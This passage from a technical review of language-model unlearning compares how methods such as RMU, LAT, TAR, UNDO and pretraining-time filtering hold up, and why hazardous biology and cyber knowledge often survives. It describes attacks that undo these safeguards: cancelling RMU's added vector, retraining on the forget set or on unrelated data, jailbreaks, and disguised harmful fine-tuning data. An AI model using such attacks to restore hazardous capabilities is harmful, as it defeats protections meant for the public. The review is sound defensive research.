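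Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and they leave the study of mechanisms to later work. They also found LAT hard to tune and tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

### Why RMU leaves so much behind

RMU gives a reason to doubt that hypothesis, because it trains directly on activations and much of the knowledge still survives. The easiest way for a model to satisfy RMU's training objective is to detect hazardous text and add the same large vector to its activations each time. The vector overwhelms the information the later layers would otherwise have used, but the weights of those layers, and any knowledge they hold, don't change.

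Researchers have checked this on the published Zephyr model by cancelling the added vector. The model again wrote coherent answers on hazardous topics, and it recovered about 71% of the biology score it had lost and about 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. The incomplete recovery could mean that RMU removed some knowledge, perhaps because the neurons that now produce the vector used to do something useful, but stronger attacks suggest that it didn't, at least for biology. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that Jakub Łucki and colleagues brought an RMU model's biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. It also reports that fine-tuning on unrelated examples restored most of the model's hazardous abilities.

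Earlier tests had looked more encouraging. Li and colleagues trained probes on models unlearned with CUT, and the probes recovered answers only slightly better than chance. They took this as evidence that CUT did more than hide the knowledge. They also attacked a larger model with automatically optimized prompts. The attack succeeded against the original within 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. Both tests suited their aim of protecting models hosted on a company's own servers, where users never have access to the weights or activations. But a probe reads only the activations, so if a method scrambles them, the probe will fail even when the later layers' weights still carry the knowledge.

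Adding LAT to RMU does not obviously solve this problem. The outer step still trains the model to produce a random vector in response to hazardous text, and LAT only makes it do so more reliably. Retraining closed about 80% of the biology gap for the model trained with gradient ascent and LAT, compared with 48% for RMU with LAT, even though gradient ascent with LAT looks more promising in principle. It trains the later layers to predict hazardous text badly even when the activations have been adjusted to improve their predictions.

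### What later comparisons found

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark study first released in October 2025, is the most direct check on Guo's result. It tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the biology part of WMDP, then retrained each model in two ways, on the forget set and on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Most methods designed for robustness held up better than the methods they were based on. RMU with LAT was the exception, as it did not consistently improve on plain RMU against retraining or jailbreaks.

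Fan and colleagues think that LAT gives only local robustness. They plotted how the loss on hazardous text changes as the weights move, and found that the surface was irregular around the LAT model and much smoother around a model trained with a method built to withstand retraining. Their explanation is plausible, because LAT prepares a model for disturbed activations, whereas retraining changes its weights. The result isn't decisive against LAT, though, because LAT depends heavily on the choice of layers and perturbation size, and a different setup might have done better.

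The study also found that a method can resist one kind of retraining and not another. Methods that push the model's predictions away from the original's, such as NPO (negative preference optimization), generally resisted retraining on hazardous text better, while methods that scramble representations, such as RMU, often did better against fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, retraining on the forget set brought the WMDP score to 0.69 for NPO and 0.79 for RMU. After training on unrelated tasks, NPO scored between 0.53 and 0.70, while RMU stayed at 0.36 or below. The RMU result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Łucki and colleagues that unrelated examples could undo RMU, so RMU's resistance probably depends on the data and settings.

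NPO also badly damages the model's general abilities. When Fan and colleagues asked for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones, the NPO model often wrote nonsense. On Qwen, it solved none of the school mathematics problems, compared with 90% for RMU. Dangerous knowledge is hard to extract from a model that can barely write, but this is not selective removal. LAT also looked less effective on written answers. On Llama, the original model's answers agreed with the correct one 70% of the time. RMU reduced this to 16%, and RMU with LAT only to 21%.

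A model trained with RMU can resist jailbreak prompts very well while keeping much of the knowledge it was meant to lose. In a second study, from August 2026, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) attacked five unlearning methods with several kinds of jailbreak and recorded the highest score any attack achieved against each method. RMU did best. On Zephyr, the strongest attack raised its biology score only from 31.7% to 36.4%, while three of the other four methods ended between 47% and 54%. Diamant and colleagues treat the highest score as a way to tell erasure from suppression, but they used the same published Zephyr model whose knowledge largely returns when someone cancels the added vector. They tested neither LAT nor retraining.

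They also tested how RMU affects knowledge of nearby subjects, using 100 safe but expert-level biology questions. The Zephyr model's accuracy on these fell from 98% to 47%, although its MMLU score dropped by only about one point. Li and colleagues had seen the same problem with CUT, which removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. One would expect this damage if the model reacts to the general topic of a text rather than to its danger. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and a human expert checked only a matching cybersecurity set, but a few bad questions are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

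The two studies disagree about jailbreaks. Fan and colleagues found representation methods generally easier to break than methods like NPO. The disagreement may be partly due to how strongly each team applied RMU. On Llama-3-8B, the RMU model scored 60% on MMLU in Fan's study but only 40% in Diamant's, where it was also much harder to jailbreak. Damage to the model's general knowledge cannot fully explain the difference, though, because RMU also resisted jailbreaks best on Zephyr, where that knowledge was almost intact.

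Other researchers have tried to repair RMU instead of replacing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step that works on the minor components of the model's representations, so relearning recovers less on WMDP. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after RMU. It reports less recovery on Llama-3.2-3B after both deliberate retraining and harmless fine-tuning, with a small loss of other abilities.

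Such gains may not last against a more determined attacker. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained models on some WMDP biology questions and tested them on others, using different learning rates. With enough variation in the learning rate, none of the existing unlearning methods it tested, including RMU, prevented relearning. Deeb and Roger found that WMDP contains near-duplicate questions, so part of that recovery may be new learning. The result is therefore better evidence that the protection fails than that the original knowledge was still there.

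Guo's papers treat localized editing and latent adversarial training separately, but the two could work together. Tian and Zhou propose such a combination, using information about the model's knowledge to choose where to unlearn and adversarial perturbations to make the unlearning more robust. They argue that RMU lacks guidance on where to act. A useful next experiment would be to train the fact-lookup layers under targeted LAT and then run Deeb and Roger's split test.

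## What protects a model whose weights an attacker can retrain?

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and replace the model when somebody finds a new attack. Users can retrain it only if the company offers that service. But *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that alter models, points out that attackers can disguise harmful training data so that the company's checks miss it. Partial removal can still be useful for a hosted model, since most users can only send prompts and RMU resisted jailbreak prompts well in Diamant's tests.

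A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls. Anyone can cancel RMU's added vector or retrain the model on their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer acts once, before release, and the attacker then chooses the data, the settings and how long to train.

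Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives retraining by an attacker. It always has a limit, because someone with enough text and computing power could teach the dangerous knowledge to a model that had never seen it. At best, removing the knowledge makes retraining as slow as teaching such a model from scratch.

### Training against simulated tampering

Targeted LAT does not train a model against changes to its weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that does:

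1. Unlearn the hazardous material with an ordinary method.
2. Simulate an attack by retraining the model for 64 steps.
3. Work out which change to the attacked weights would make the model worse at hazardous text.
4. Apply that change to the weights from before the attack, while also training the model to keep its other abilities.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks, 750 times in all.

In symbols, training looks for the weights *θ* that minimize

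*λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)*

where *attack(θ)* is the weights after a simulated attack, and the two *λ* values balance tamper resistance against other abilities. The choice of *L_TR* turned out to be crucial. When it simply rewarded bad predictions of hazardous text, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible words eventually blocked the whole simulated attack.

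The team then tried up to 26 retraining attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on WMDP in percent. Figures marked "attacked" are averages over the attacks. Guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Original | RMU | RMU, attacked | TAR | TAR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
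| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

These results are much better than RMU's, but TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10.6 points on average, compared with less than two points for RMU. The averages also make TAR look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against attacks that train a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training. Zloczower and colleagues report that Xiangyu Qi's team later overturned some of the original conclusions about TAR by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the data.

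Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps retraining the model. They applied six other defences to four open models and retrained each model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. One defence kept Zephyr's score below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable than the original even before the attack.

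These tests mostly measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests. A model can become compliant again without learning any new facts, so the removal of knowledge might withstand retraining for longer. But TAR probably shares the weakness that Zloczower and colleagues identify, because it also trains against short simulated attacks and nothing maintains the protection after release.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* suggests why simulated attacks help. Training identifies which weights to change by their effect on the output. Once unlearning has hidden a piece of knowledge, that knowledge no longer affects the output, so training cannot remove what remains of it in the weights. A simulated attack makes the knowledge affect the output again, so unlearning can continue. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training optimizes how a model will respond to later training.

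Selectivity was the other thing that reliably helped. When the team made a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, the model also forgot that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The unlearning had probably damaged how the model processed the word "capital" in such sentences. Retraining on other capitals could then repair that damage and restore the fact about Paris, which would explain why models in Deeb and Roger's test recovered facts that weren't in the retraining data. The team's remedy, Disruption Masking, changes a weight only if the change needed for forgetting has the same sign as the change that would help on the retain set. Combined with simulated attacks, it outperformed TAR by 40% in the team's comparisons.

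In one of their less successful experiments, they located the circuit behind the unwanted knowledge once and kept training against it. At first this worked about as well as simulating attacks, but the circuit appeared to go out of date as unlearning continued, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that circuits shift during training.

In the comments on the report, a reader who is evidently Fabien Roger, Deeb's co-author, argues that meta-learning methods tend to be weak against attacks that were not used in training. He expects scrubbing the weights with random noise to work better for high-stakes uses. The team replied that meta-learning had seemed to generalize fairly well in their experiments, though they had not checked this rigorously.

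### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Roger's example of scrubbing is UNDO, a method from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, also contains some of the best evidence for Guo's diagnosis that training on outputs leaves knowledge behind. The team trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. This is as good as output-level unlearning can get, since the oracle never learned Korean. Yet when the team trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model picked up the language much faster than the oracle.

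They also trained a third model, with random starting weights, to copy the same outputs, a process called distillation. When later trained on Korean, it learned about as slowly as the oracle. The two copies differed only in their starting weights. The bilingual model already had Korean in its weights, and once its outputs matched the oracle's, further training did not push it to erase the Korean that remained. The random model had no Korean and could learn only what showed in the oracle's outputs. For the same reason, distillation into a random model doesn't pass on suppressed knowledge, which is in the original model's weights but hardly shows in its outputs.

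A developer has no oracle to copy, so the team next used three ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU, to make the teachers. The new models relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result was weakest for RMU in an experiment on removing multiplication and division. A new model can inherit its teacher's faults, and the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it should have forgotten and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it should have kept.

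Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so UNDO resets the old one only partly:

*new starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise*

UNDO then distils the unlearned model into this damaged copy to repair it. A larger *α* erases more of the old network, so the repair takes more computing. *β* sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But these figures come from models with 100 and 300 million parameters that learned artificial tasks. For a leading model, 60% of the cost of pretraining would still be an enormous sum.

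UNDO's results on WMDP were more modest. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, it slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute the modest results to too little repair, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. They also used a mild reset, with *α* at 0.25 and *β* at zero, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise, so much of the old network's structure probably survived. The method makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because applying unlearning to the large model first takes little extra compute.

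### Acting before the model learns

Another option is to keep hazardous material out of the training data. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, O'Brien and colleagues showed in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that this resists retraining better than unlearning does. But hazardous documents are hard to separate from harmless ones. Their biology classifier could catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and removing them all meant losing over 8% of the training data. Filtering also cannot stop an attacker from putting the missing information in the prompt, and it cannot help a model that has already been trained.

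*Beyond Data Filtering* tests a way to train a model on all the data and remove one subject afterwards. The team trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. The team switched the reserved parts off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them, and trained the whole model as usual on the rest. After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

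The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, unlabelled text about it mostly changes those weights too. In a separate experiment on removing Spanish, the team left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the model learned no more Spanish than it would have from ordinary training on 2% of that unlabelled text.

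Retraining the Wikipedia model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model took 350 steps, compared with 50 after RMU. A model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science also took 350, so the sevenfold difference is about as large as removal could make it. This removal required about 6% more computing for the same general ability. However, the model was too small for WMDP scores to be meaningful, so the only evidence is how well it predicts biology text.

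This method depends on location as much as Guo's does, but the developer chooses the location in advance instead of looking for it in a finished model. In LACUNA, too, edits to known locations resisted attack at least as well as any other method. Guo therefore seems to be right that it matters which weights change. The harder part is finding the right weights in a model that nobody built with removal in mind, and a developer who controls pretraining may do better to avoid that problem. This comparison is indirect, though, because *Beyond Data Filtering* used RMU as its unlearning baseline and did not test lookup edits.

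*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the idea to millions of separate sources. Its models have some MLP neurons that are always active and a large pool of others, from which each source gets its own random selection. In the Wikipedia model, all articles shared 500 neurons per layer, and each used 100 more from a pool of 8,000. A fact found in only one article tends to end up in the neurons selected for that article, because fewer other articles interfere with it there, and this leaves the shared neurons little to learn about it.

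They also trained a model with one billion parameters on the seven Harry Potter books and general web text, then disabled the books' neurons. When they retrained it on part of the books, it relearned them about as fast as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, ten steps of retraining reversed NPO on an ordinary model. A developer who published the weights would also have to set the books' neurons to zero, because otherwise anyone could switch them back on.

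Hazardous knowledge would be harder to remove this way, because the method is designed to keep facts that appear in many sources, and much dangerous biology is spread over many papers. A developer could group those papers into one source, but only before training, and removing anything that doesn't match a predefined source is still an open problem. Ghosal and colleagues also have not tested whether the separation persists through the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

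### Removing a skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing hazardous training material from one of the strongest open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, Moonshot made cuts to both the training text and the environments in which the model practised tasks, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

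The cuts lowered the share of tasks the model completed from 90.5% to 81%. That put it below a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%, and so met Moonshot's aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3%, so the new model kept more than four fifths of its improvement even without the attack material.

This isn't a clean test of filtering before pretraining. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model builds on K3's base and differs mainly in its later training, so it may still have whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The large improvement must have come mostly from something other than the removed material, most likely better general programming and problem-solving.

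The case suggests that skills are harder to remove than facts. A model cannot reason its way to an athlete's sport once that fact has been removed, but a model that reads code well and can try things out may work out how to exploit a flaw it was never trained on. Editing a lookup layer would not help much with that skill, because it does not depend on retrieving one particular fact. Hazardous biology probably involves both facts and skills, and WMDP's multiple-choice questions mostly test facts, so a method could do well on WMDP and still leave much of the skill in place.
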